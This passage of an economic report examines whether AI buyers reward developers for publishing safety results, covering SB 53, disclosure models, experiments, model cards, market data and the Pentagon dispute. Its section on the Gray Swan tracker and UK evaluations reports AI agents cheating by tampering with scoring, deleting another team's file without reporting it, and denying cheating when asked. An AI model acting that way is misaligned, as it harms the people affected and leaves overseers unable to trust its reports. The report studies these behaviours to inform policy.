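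Ding's model offers a reason for this secrecy. If the law forced developers to publish every danger, the competitor in the earlier example would speed up every time. If developers can instead choose between a public warning worth 2 and a confidential report to defenders worth 1.8, the competitor speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. Advanced developers then report 36% of dangers instead of 11.4%, just over half of them in confidence. But customers can't reward a report they never hear about. If customers supplied half of the public warning's value of 2, a confidential report would be worth at most 1. The competitor would then speed up after 50% of public warnings, and advanced developers would report only 20% of dangers. California's confidential summaries also go to a state office, which would have to pass the information on before anyone could repair anything.

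### What early compliance shows

The evidence from the first year concerns gaps in the California law more than violations of it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a September 2026 article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which reported that the law did not cover the first break-ins by rogue AI systems. Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to include only those that actually cause harm. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the break-ins anyway, so the law can't fully explain what they disclose. Curi reports that a federal task force announced in October that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately.

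Critics also doubt that anyone will check what developers publish under the law. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law leads developers to disclose their intentions but does not verify that they comply. The advocacy group ARI makes the same complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), though it credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the law a critical first step but says that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

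Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which is about training-data laws, argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule if obeying it would expose the developer to more serious liability. Similarly, a developer might prefer a $1 million fine to publishing a safety result that would help thousands of plaintiffs. SB 53 doesn't create new liability for harm, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), but plaintiffs can still sue under older laws. The law's exception for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a true admission.

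*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks form a written record that regulators can use if a claim proves false. It concedes that a developer could understate a risk if nobody outside the company can check. A written record is most useful after something has gone wrong, and by then customers have already made their choice.

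### What remains voluntary

Customers can still influence a lot of what developers disclose under SB 53. The law requires large developers to describe the role of any outside evaluators, but not to hire them. It requires summaries, so a developer can still decide whether to publish enough detail for others to repeat a test. Developers with revenue below $500 million don't have to publish their risk assessments at all.

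The law also requires little disclosure about ordinary failures. A large developer must report on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it need not publish how often the model invents figures in a tax return. Customers have more reason to pay for information about the tax errors. The case that customers matter little is therefore strongest for tests of catastrophic danger, which the law already covers and most customers would ignore, and much weaker for tests of reliability.

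Developers do sometimes go beyond the minimum. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their strongest in-house models to assess the risks of using such models inside the companies. The paper also suggests that developers could publish their confidential quarterly reports with the sensitive parts removed. This would take little extra work, since they have to write the reports anyway, so even mild interest from customers might make it worthwhile.

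In *AI Model Facts*, Perault expects companies to compete to give customers the most useful information, whatever minimum the law sets. He points to the transparency reports that search and social media companies publish about content moderation. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and wants any legal duty to be light. His example is also ambiguous, because politicians were pressing those companies to be more open at the time, so customers may have had little to do with the reports.

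Courts may leave more safety disclosure voluntary. Perault describes two cases in which a federal appeals court blocked, on free speech grounds, California laws that required technology companies to publish or report their views on contested subjects. He argues that a law requiring developers to speculate about future safety risks would fail for the same reason. A requirement to report the results of completed tests looks easier to defend, because those results are closer to plain fact.

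How much rivals and liability matter also depends partly on customers. In Ding's model, the competitor speeds up because it hopes to win a contested market or contract. If customers were slow to switch to the most capable system, the competitor would have less to gain. If it had to be at least 60% sure that the developer was advanced before speeding up was worthwhile, it would never speed up, and when *b* is 1.5, advanced developers would publish 30% of the dangers they found instead of 8.6%. Under deception law, a misleading safety claim is generally illegal only if it would affect what a reasonable customer does.

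## Whether buyers notice and understand safety results

A developer gains nothing by publishing a safety result that its customers don't read, and risks little by withholding one they won't miss. The view that buyers reward publication and the argument that publication can start a price war both depend on buyers reading the results, but only the first also depends on buyers being suspicious when a developer withholds results.

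### Buyers who overlook silence and buyers who read nothing

In the earlier example, where publishing costs $10 and buyers pay $1 for each point of safety, every buyer is suspicious of silence and only developers that score below 20 publish nothing. Suppose instead that half the buyers read whatever a developer publishes, but think nothing of it when a developer publishes no result. They assume that a silent developer is average and pay it $50. The other half still pay it *t*/2, where *t* is the cut-off score for publishing. On average, a silent developer receives 0.25*t* + 25, so:

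*t* − 10 = 0.25*t* + 25, which gives *t* ≈ 47.

The share of developers that stay silent rises from 20% to 47%. The silent developers' systems are worth about $23 on average, so the inattentive buyers overpay by about $27. A developer that scored 40 would keep $30 if it published and almost $37 if it stayed silent.

Making publication free would not solve this. The equation becomes *t* = 0.25*t* + 25, and a third of developers still publish nothing.

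Other buyers may not read safety results. They pay every developer $50 whether or not it publishes, which makes publishing less rewarding without making silence more attractive. If half the buyers don't read the results, a developer has to recover the $10 cost of publishing from the other half, and the cut-off for publishing rises to 40. If publishing is free, the buyers who don't read have no effect on which developers publish, because those who do read still give every developer except the worst a reason to publish.

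| Share of buyers with the problem | Silent developers if these buyers overlook silence | Silent developers if these buyers read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 36% | 27% |
| 50% | 47% | 40% |
| 80% | 56% | 100% |

Real markets probably contain both buyers who notice when a developer doesn't publish a safety result and buyers who don't. Those who don't notice aren't necessarily careless. A bank's purchasing team may study a system card closely and still not see that a test is missing, because it doesn't know which tests to expect.

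### Whether people are suspicious of silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) provides evidence from a laboratory experiment that people overlook silence. Participants played a simple game in which a "sender" had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a "receiver" then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed.

A game of this kind might use a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The receiver earns more by guessing close to the number, and the sender earns more when the guess is high. Unraveling requires receivers to treat a blank message as a 1. If they guess 2.5 instead, senders holding a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent. The right guess would then be 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, so the receivers' guess is a full point too high.

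Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average, so senders who kept quiet were mostly making a sensible choice. Receivers also acted in line with their own beliefs, but many weren't suspicious enough when senders withheld information.

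This supports the direction of the worked example, but not its exact numbers. Nobody has measured what share of AI buyers overlook silence, and the buyers who overlook it may still value a silent developer somewhat below average. If the inattentive half paid a silent developer $35 instead of $50, 37% of developers would stay silent instead of 47%. Competition may not help buyers judge silence, since it didn't in Sheth's experiment.

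Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", which suggests that experience can teach people to distrust silence. AI buyers do get some feedback. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, according to its page *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. The agent was overeager in 43% of them and did something destructive in 17%. The complaints show that some users find out about everyday failures without reading a safety evaluation. They can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because they are unverified, were categorized by a language model, and come from places such as GitHub, where programmers gather.

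Buyers will learn to distrust gaps in safety reporting only if they connect a failure with what the developer left out. A programmer whose agent deletes a folder will probably blame the agent and not check whether the system card reported a test for that behaviour. For the most serious dangers, buyers may get no feedback until it is too late.

### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* tested whether people can use information about AI systems once they have it. The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for each correct answer.

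Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The bad ones, called "lemons" after the economists' term for defective used cars, made up three, six or nine of the ten systems, depending on the group. The researchers didn't tell participants how many lemons there were, and they replaced all ten systems after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score. A low score always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons had high scores, much as a real model can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. With full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which identified every lemon. The researchers tested full disclosure on only one group, which had 30 people and nine lemons among the systems. The other six groups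 had 50 people each.

From earlier studies, the researchers expected people to answer about 55% of the questions correctly on their own. The experiment's settings imply these success rates for someone who always used an AI system:

| | Three lemons | Six lemons | Nine lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing any system at random | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Choosing at random among those with high scores | 81% | 65% | 34% |

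Partial disclosure had no significant effect on how often participants used the AI systems, whether there were three, six or nine lemons. With six lemons, it should have increased use, because a typical participant would do better relying on the AI systems if accuracy scores were shown, but better deciding alone if they were not. Across the groups with and without scores, participants handed over 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine.

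The scores changed which systems people chose. Participants who saw them picked significantly fewer lemons at every level. With three lemons, they earned about 36 coins more per ten decisions than participants without scores, or 1.2 extra correct answers. With six, they earned about 24 coins more. With nine, they earned only 8 coins more, which was not statistically significant, because most systems with high scores were lemons too.

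When there were nine lemons, full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, the value of about three correct answers. Yet participants handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right nine times in ten. By making the rest themselves, they lost an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment, almost a fifth of what they could have expected to earn. The researchers suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI.

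These results suggest that a developer with a good system, and the means to prove it, would have a strong reason to publish. With nine lemons, one good system and no information to tell them apart, people handed over about a third of their decisions. The good system would have received a tenth of those, or about 3% of all decisions. With full disclosure it received more than half, although many people still preferred their own judgement.

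Partial disclosure gives some developers an incentive to hide weaknesses. When six systems are lemons, two of them have high accuracy scores, and participants can't tell these two from the four good ones. Their developers would gain by publishing their accuracy and withholding information about their data. As buyers get better at using one published number, selective disclosure becomes more profitable for any developer that scores well only on that number.

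Participants without scores also barely improved their estimates of how common lemons were, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. This makes it less likely that feedback will teach AI buyers to be suspicious. But participants saw only one right or wrong answer from each system, which is much less informative than being told exactly what a silent seller was hiding.

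The experiment probably overstates how well buyers would understand real safety results. Only people who answered every comprehension question correctly could take part. Participants saw a system's scores as soon as they moved the cursor over it, and the scores were always true. Participants also knew how often a high score was misleading, which no AI buyer knows. The scores measured accuracy on the participant's own task, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to evidence that a system endangers others. It also didn't test whether people would distrust a seller that withheld its scores, because no seller had chosen to do so.

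### What happened when models got model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest older study of a real AI market, examined 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Cards for the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. This doesn't show that users prefer documented models, because developers may document a model more thoroughly once it becomes popular.

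Most cards left out information a cautious user would want. While 74% described how the developer had trained the model, only 17% had a section on its limitations and 15% a section on evaluation. Among the top 100, 39% had a limitations section and 47% an evaluation section. But a long limitations section isn't always informative. Of the limitations sections in the top 100, 89% contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not for production use.

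Some of this has changed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, though the sample is too small for the two figures to be strictly comparable. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how far people can explain what the model does. Chae and colleagues' study of the 500 most popular models suggests that developers have become better at filling in model cards than at describing how their models fail.

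Liang and colleagues also tested whether model cards affect downloads. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, spent around 40 minutes per model writing a card of about 600 words. The team then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards it left unchanged.

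Downloads rose by 29% (plausible range 11% to 48%) for the 16 models that got model cards in the week of 14 November 2022, while the comparison group showed no significant change. For the 26 models that got cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the comparison group's 2.4%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. That explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were online over the same holiday. It is at least as likely that a few models in the smaller batch happened to become more popular. The researchers call for larger trials.

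Even if cards raise downloads, the trial can't show that safety information was the reason. The new cards also explained what the models were for and how to use them, which is useful even to someone who doesn't care about safety. Downloads were free, so nobody had to decide whether a safer model was worth paying more for. A better trial would add only a safety section to some cards, with good results for some models and bad results for others. If downloads rose in both cases, users would be responding to the added documentation rather than to how safe the models were.

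Developers of advanced commercial models publish more safety results than most customers could read. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological, chemical and hacking abilities, on AI that improves itself, and on safeguards. For biological abilities, it has separate tests for "High" and "Critical" levels. One page is titled "Blocker Deception", a term few customers would understand without help.

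Some people read these documents on behalf of others. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card section by section for his newsletter subscribers, skipping whatever looks "exactly the way you would expect". An expert like him may also notice when a developer stops reporting a test. But he selects what is new and important for people who follow AI, so a clinic that wants to know how often the model misreads a prescription may need a part he skips.

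### Two markets where publication became compulsory

*When Life Gives You AI* summarises studies of how buyers respond when sellers must disclose information about their products. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grades in a 2003 paper. Prominent grades moved customers towards restaurants with better grades, and restaurants also improved their practices. Alan Mathios studied nutrition labels on salad dressings in 2000. Before the labels became compulsory, makers of healthier products tended to use them and makers of less healthy ones often didn't. Once everyone had to use them, people changed what they bought.

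The change in buying suggests that shoppers had not treated a missing label as a bad sign. If they had already assumed that unlabelled dressings were high in fat, compulsory labels would have changed sales little. In one respect this is better evidence than Jin and colleagues' experiment, because shoppers were spending their own money on a familiar product. However, some may have guessed that a dressing was fatty without realising how fatty, and others may have known but paid more attention once the figure was on the bottle.

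Both examples involve harm to the buyer, who eats the dressing or gets food poisoning, so they are little evidence of whether people would avoid an AI system because it might endanger strangers. Both kinds of information are also easy to use. A diner can understand a hygiene grade at the door, and a shopper can quickly compare the fat in two bottles. California's SB 53 makes it harder for developers to disclose nothing, but it doesn't require a grade or a common scale, so it doesn't make the results much easier to understand.

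### Whether outside ratings solve the problem

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that comes much closer to a hygiene grade. It reports results from 17 benchmarks and has pages on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests and runs them on new models itself. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out that most public information about the safety of AI models comes from their developers. One aim of the tracker is to help businesses judge the risks of using a particular model.

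The benchmark that attracted the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

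| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures are easy to understand, and news outlets reported them within days. In TechRadar, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than others. Because Gray Swan tests the models itself, a developer can't avoid a bad score by withholding its own results. The tracker therefore avoids both problems in the worked example, though only for cheating.

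Such ratings could also matter to buyers with different motives. A company that mainly wants a low price could rule out every model that cheats in more than 10% of runs, then choose the cheapest of the rest. A company that wants to impress its clients could tell them its agents use the top-ranked model, since first place in a public ranking might confer status even though a low cheating rate normally doesn't. The tracker was only a few days old when these reports appeared, and nobody has yet shown that it changed what anyone bought.

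Buyers could still draw the wrong conclusion from a single figure. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer who remembers only which developer did well could choose badly. At the top of the table, the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% is three runs in a thousand, too small to justify paying more.

Rankings also depend on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In July, 茄子 (2026) reported in *最新安全评估报告* that in tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. OpenAI's models did worse than Anthropic's on these tests but better on Gray Swan's. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were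 different, but a buyer who had seen only one would have a different idea of which developer to trust from a buyer who had seen only the other.

Buyers would struggle to determine for themselves whether a model cheats. The institute found that models didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked them, and that reading a model's written reasoning didn't reveal every case. Someone who hands a long task to an agent may see only the agent's report that it has finished. Cheating is therefore partly a credence problem, like a wrong legal answer that a chatbot's user never discovers. An outside rating is more useful for detecting cheating than for errors that customers can easily spot.

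The more dangers a tracker covers, the harder its results become for buyers to understand. Gray Swan divides its results into nine risk areas, from chemical weapons to bias. A hospital and a bank may care about different areas, and neither can decide from the cheating rate alone. A single grade would be simpler, but someone would have to decide how many cheating incidents are as bad as one successful attempt to get help with a weapon. A good grade could also hide a serious weakness, much as a high accuracy score hid some of the lemons.

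A popular rating also gives developers a reason to improve the score by any means available. *When Life Gives You AI* notes that public report cards in health care led some providers to be selective about which patients they treated. An AI developer might similarly train its model to avoid the kinds of cheating that appear in a test while leaving others alone. Gray Swan makes this harder by keeping its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but outsiders then can't examine the questions to judge whether the test is good.

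Even an excellent rating might not lead developers to publish more. If customers trust Gray Swan's figure for cheating, a developer gains little by publishing its own and might reasonably stop. Outsiders can't easily measure how a model behaved inside the company before release, or what it can do without its safeguards. Buyers still depend on the developer for those results, and a high rank on a public tracker could make them less likely to ask for them.

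A different kind of rating would address this more directly by listing the tests a developer should have run and marking each one it hasn't reported. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues compiled, already examines what large developers disclose, though it covers much more than safety tests. In the worked example, if a short public list of missing results cut the share of buyers who overlook them from 50% to 10%, the share of developers that don't publish their results would fall from 47% to 27%. Compiling such a list would require no access to the models, but the compilers would have to agree on which tests every developer should run, and a developer could still satisfy the list with a weak version of each test.

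## What AI buyers respond to when they choose

Buyers who notice and understand a safety result may still choose an AI system for other reasons. Sales data show fairly well how much price matters to buyers, but it is harder to tell whether those who pay more do so for quality or for a brand name. The evidence on what buyers would pay for safety is indirect, because the studies of real purchases don't compare systems by their published safety results.

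### How buyers respond to a lower price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of AI models through one connection. Several companies on OpenRouter often host the same open model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, at different and frequently changing prices. The economists could therefore see how a host's sales changed with its price while the model stayed the same.

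One estimate of the price elasticity is 1.11, so a host that raises its price by 1% sells about 1.1% fewer tokens. The estimate was only 0.55 without an adjustment for differences between models, because better models cost more and also attract more use.

Suppose a host sells 100 million tokens a day at $1 per million and spends 50 cents to supply each million, for a daily profit of $50. If it cuts its price by 10%, it sells about 112 million tokens and its revenue rises to $101, but its profit falls to $45 because it supplies more tokens. If it raises its price by 10%, it loses about 10% of its sales, but its profit rises to $54. A seller facing this elasticity has little reason to start a price war.

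Customers probably respond more strongly over months than over days. If the elasticity stayed at 1.11, a host would make the most profit by charging about ten times its running costs, which would be hard to sustain when more than 20 companies host some of the same models. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 1.5. Part of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which factors in price when picking a host for customers who haven't chosen one. Closed models such as Claude, which only the developer and its partners can run, aren't in the estimate because their hosts nearly all charge the same price.

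These results bear on Hotz and Xiao's argument that publishing a good safety result can start a price war. Hosts of the same open model sell nearly identical products, yet not all of their customers switch to the cheapest host within days. But open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability, so this kind of competition may eventually push prices very low. Demirer and colleagues did not test whether safety information makes buyers more sensitive to price.

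### Why buyers pay more for closed models

Most tokens sold on OpenRouter still come from closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models averaged 80% of monthly tokens and brought in over 95% of revenue, at about six times the price of open ones. Closed models performed only about 10% better on major benchmarks, and open models usually caught up within months.

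Some buyers on OpenRouter chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. In summer 2025, buyers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 much more than Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B, which beat it on both counts. Nagle and Yue calculate that moving all such buyers to better open models would have cut average prices by about 70%. Many buyers were therefore considering more than price and benchmark scores.

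One explanation is that closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss. Nagle and Yue mention safety and the tendency to make things up. If this is the reason, some buyers may already be paying for safety, perhaps because they have tried the models on their own work.

There is good evidence that people care about qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, studied votes on LMArena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two models and pick the better one. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote, so brand couldn't have influenced the choice. Voters tended to prefer models with high benchmark scores, but they also responded to tone, readability and formatting. They strongly disliked tentative answers, so a developer that trains its model to admit uncertainty might lose votes. However, the votes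 don't measure what people would pay, because neither answer had a price.

Trust may also explain part of the premium. A large developer is easier to hold responsible if something goes wrong, and some buyers worry that a foreign model will leak their data. Nagle and Yue found that some organisations wrongly believed that using any open model would expose their data to competitors. A developer could earn trust by publishing safety results, but it could also earn it just by being well known.

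Switching costs are a weaker explanation on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because its customers can change models without building a new connection. They may still have to rewrite instructions tuned to a particular model. Ramp, an expense-management company that tracks its customers' payments, reports in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that 52% of businesses that use Anthropic or OpenAI use both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers switched from another supplier.

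A business that pays two developers may do nearly all its work with one. In Demirer and colleagues' Azure data, which run to June 2025, more than half of firms used a single model in a given month. Most of the others put more than 90% of their use into one model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it took users on OpenRouter almost entirely from the previous Sonnet model rather than from competitors. Customers may have been loyal to the brand, used to how Claude behaves, or convinced that it was best for their work.

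Some buyers probably haven't noticed better offers. Nagle and Yue point out that some could also have switched to another closed model that was cheaper and better. Distrust of open models can't explain why those buyers didn't switch.

### Whether buyers are paying for status

In *How did Anthropic do it?*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says he thinks status may partly explain how buyers choose between AI developers. He suggests that choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI could become "a signal of identity as much as a choice of technology", much like the coloured message bubbles that show whether someone has an iPhone. He sees signs in Ramp's data that something similar is already happening.

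Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that 80% of businesses backed by venture capital pay for AI, compared with 64% of those backed by private equity and 45% of the rest. Venture-backed firms lead in every industry Ramp tracks, including construction. Kharazian attributes this partly to investors' expectation that companies will use the latest tools, and asks what investor would now fund a founder who doesn't use AI. A founder who buys AI to reassure investors is buying it partly for status.

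However, investors also arrange group deals on software and tend to back people who like new technology, so the gap doesn't measure status. It also concerns whether a business buys AI at all, rather than which developer it chooses. Anthropic leads OpenAI among venture-backed firms, by 66% to 59%, but a founder could satisfy most investors by using either.

Sales data can't show whether buyers pay extra for status or for other reasons. Three companies that pay extra for Claude would look the same in the data even if one trusts Anthropic with its data, another has spent months adapting its software to Claude, and the third wants investors to know which model it uses.

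### What consumers say they would pay for

Surveys can cover things that sales data leave out. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for the marketing-technology company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each participant chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither, and gave the main reason for each choice. The plans differed in price and three other features.

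| Feature | Value to users per month | Share of choices where it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price | – | 38% |
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No use of conversations for training | $2.97 | 16% |

Price was the most common reason, but participants cared most about another feature in about three out of five choices. These shares depend on what the plans offered, and all four would probably have been lower if the plans had also differed in how well the assistant worked.

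Zou didn't include safety results among the features, so the survey can't show what consumers would pay for them. The closest feature it did include is human review, because users can't normally tell whether someone is reading their conversations and must rely on the developer's word. The $11.20 figure suggests that such a promise can be valuable if people believe it. Participants had no reason to doubt the promise in a hypothetical plan, but real customers might.

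Participants were also protecting themselves. The value they put on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 a month for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. A test of whether a model helps people make weapons mainly protects strangers, so these figures don't show what a customer would pay for it.

People may also pay less in practice than they say they would. Only 18% of participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Zou also left out the choices in which participants took neither plan, so the dollar values describe only people who would accept one of the plans, not the many users who would rather pay nothing.

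People don't necessarily choose the AI assistant they trust more. Of the 592 participants who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% ranked Claude higher. Yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who knew of it and didn't use it. Using Claude may make people trust it, or people who trust it may be more likely to use it. If trust comes from use, safety publications may have little effect on it.

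More trust might bring in paying customers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for AI agents to do various tasks. Among those willing to pay, however, trust had no significant link with the amount. A developer that earned trust by publishing its safety evaluations might therefore gain subscribers without being able to charge each of them more. But the study measured trust in AI generally, and people who trust AI more may differ in other ways that affect their willingness to pay.

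*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) comes closer to testing demand for safety, using a choice experiment to measure how important different ethical principles in AI systems are to users. It does not measure what they would pay for a better result on a safety test, and no published experiment appears to have offered AI buyers a choice between systems with different prices and safety ratings.

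Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could add published results to Zou's plans on how often the assistant cheats on tasks and how often it helps with dangerous requests. The first result would show how much buyers pay to protect themselves, and the second would show how much they pay to protect others. If the researchers told half the participants that other people would see their choice, they could also estimate how much status adds to what buyers pay.

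### What customers did after the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, customers had an unusual chance to react to a developer's position on safety. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous operations or mass surveillance of Americans, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026). Dario Amodei publicly defended the refusal on 26 February, while the Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a supply risk. The Pentagon then applied the label. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 28 February.

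Consumers reacted within days. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower that Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then 25%, or 60% over the two days. On 28 February, almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before.

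The damage to ChatGPT was smaller than this suggests. Its daily American users fell by 13% on Saturday 28 February and fell further on Sunday, but were then only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the fall was probably a normal weekend lull. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

Claude kept growing. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 288 million in February and 722 million in March. Credit-card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) show that Claude had 75% more paying consumers by June than in January.

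The dispute can't explain all of this growth. Anthropic had released new tools for programmers and office workers in January, and its Super Bowl advertisements had mocked ChatGPT for showing ads. TechCrunch's card data, from about 28 million American consumers, show that new subscriptions climbed especially sharply between the first reports of the dispute in late January and Amodei's statement, when the advertisements also ran. In the same data, OpenAI was still gaining paying subscribers rapidly. The daily figures are better evidence that the dispute mattered, because the advertisements and the January tools can't easily explain a sudden jump at the end of February.

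Businesses' motives are harder to determine. The share of Ramp's business customers paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March, so the Pentagon's label didn't deter them. But the previous month had also set a record for growth, so many businesses were probably adopting Claude for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

The consumer response is some evidence that buyers consider harm to others. Some people apparently subscribed to Claude because Anthropic refused to supply autonomous weapons, though the refusal doesn't make Claude any better at writing an email. Their motives may have been mixed, since Americans could also fear surveillance of themselves, and some may have wanted friends to know that they had switched.

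But these customers were responding to a refusal that had been in the news for weeks, which anyone could understand without reading a system card, rather than to a safety evaluation. A developer could conclude from the episode that taking a public stand attracts customers and still see no commercial reason to publish its test results.

### Which buyers look price-driven

Users of free chatbots seem the most price-driven. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that only 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users were paying subscribers in February 2026. Free users may still leave for another free chatbot that seems safer or better, but a developer can't charge them more for a good safety result.

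Some paying consumers care much less about price. In March 2026, the average paying Anthropic customer in the United States spent $63, compared with $22 for OpenAI, according to card data in Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (2026). Frommer thinks this is because more people are buying Claude's $100 and $200 plans, or paying for extra use, to make things with it. That looks like demand for quality, although most new Claude subscribers earlier in the year had chosen the $20 plan.

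The models software developers choose, and the prices they pay, depend on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that people using OpenRouter for translation paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens and mostly chose less capable models. Those trying to raise a website's search ranking paid $1.40, and programmers used the most capable models on average. Legal users paid only 16 cents, even though a legal mistake can be expensive. High stakes therefore don't guarantee that a buyer will pay for a better model, though a few large customers could have pulled the legal average down.

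Programmers don't all behave alike. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, a popular coding app offered it free, and within a week it had a very large share of use on OpenRouter. But use of Claude 4 Sonnet, a more expensive model popular with programmers, continued on its existing trend. The free model seems to have attracted mostly new use rather than drawing away Claude's paying customers.

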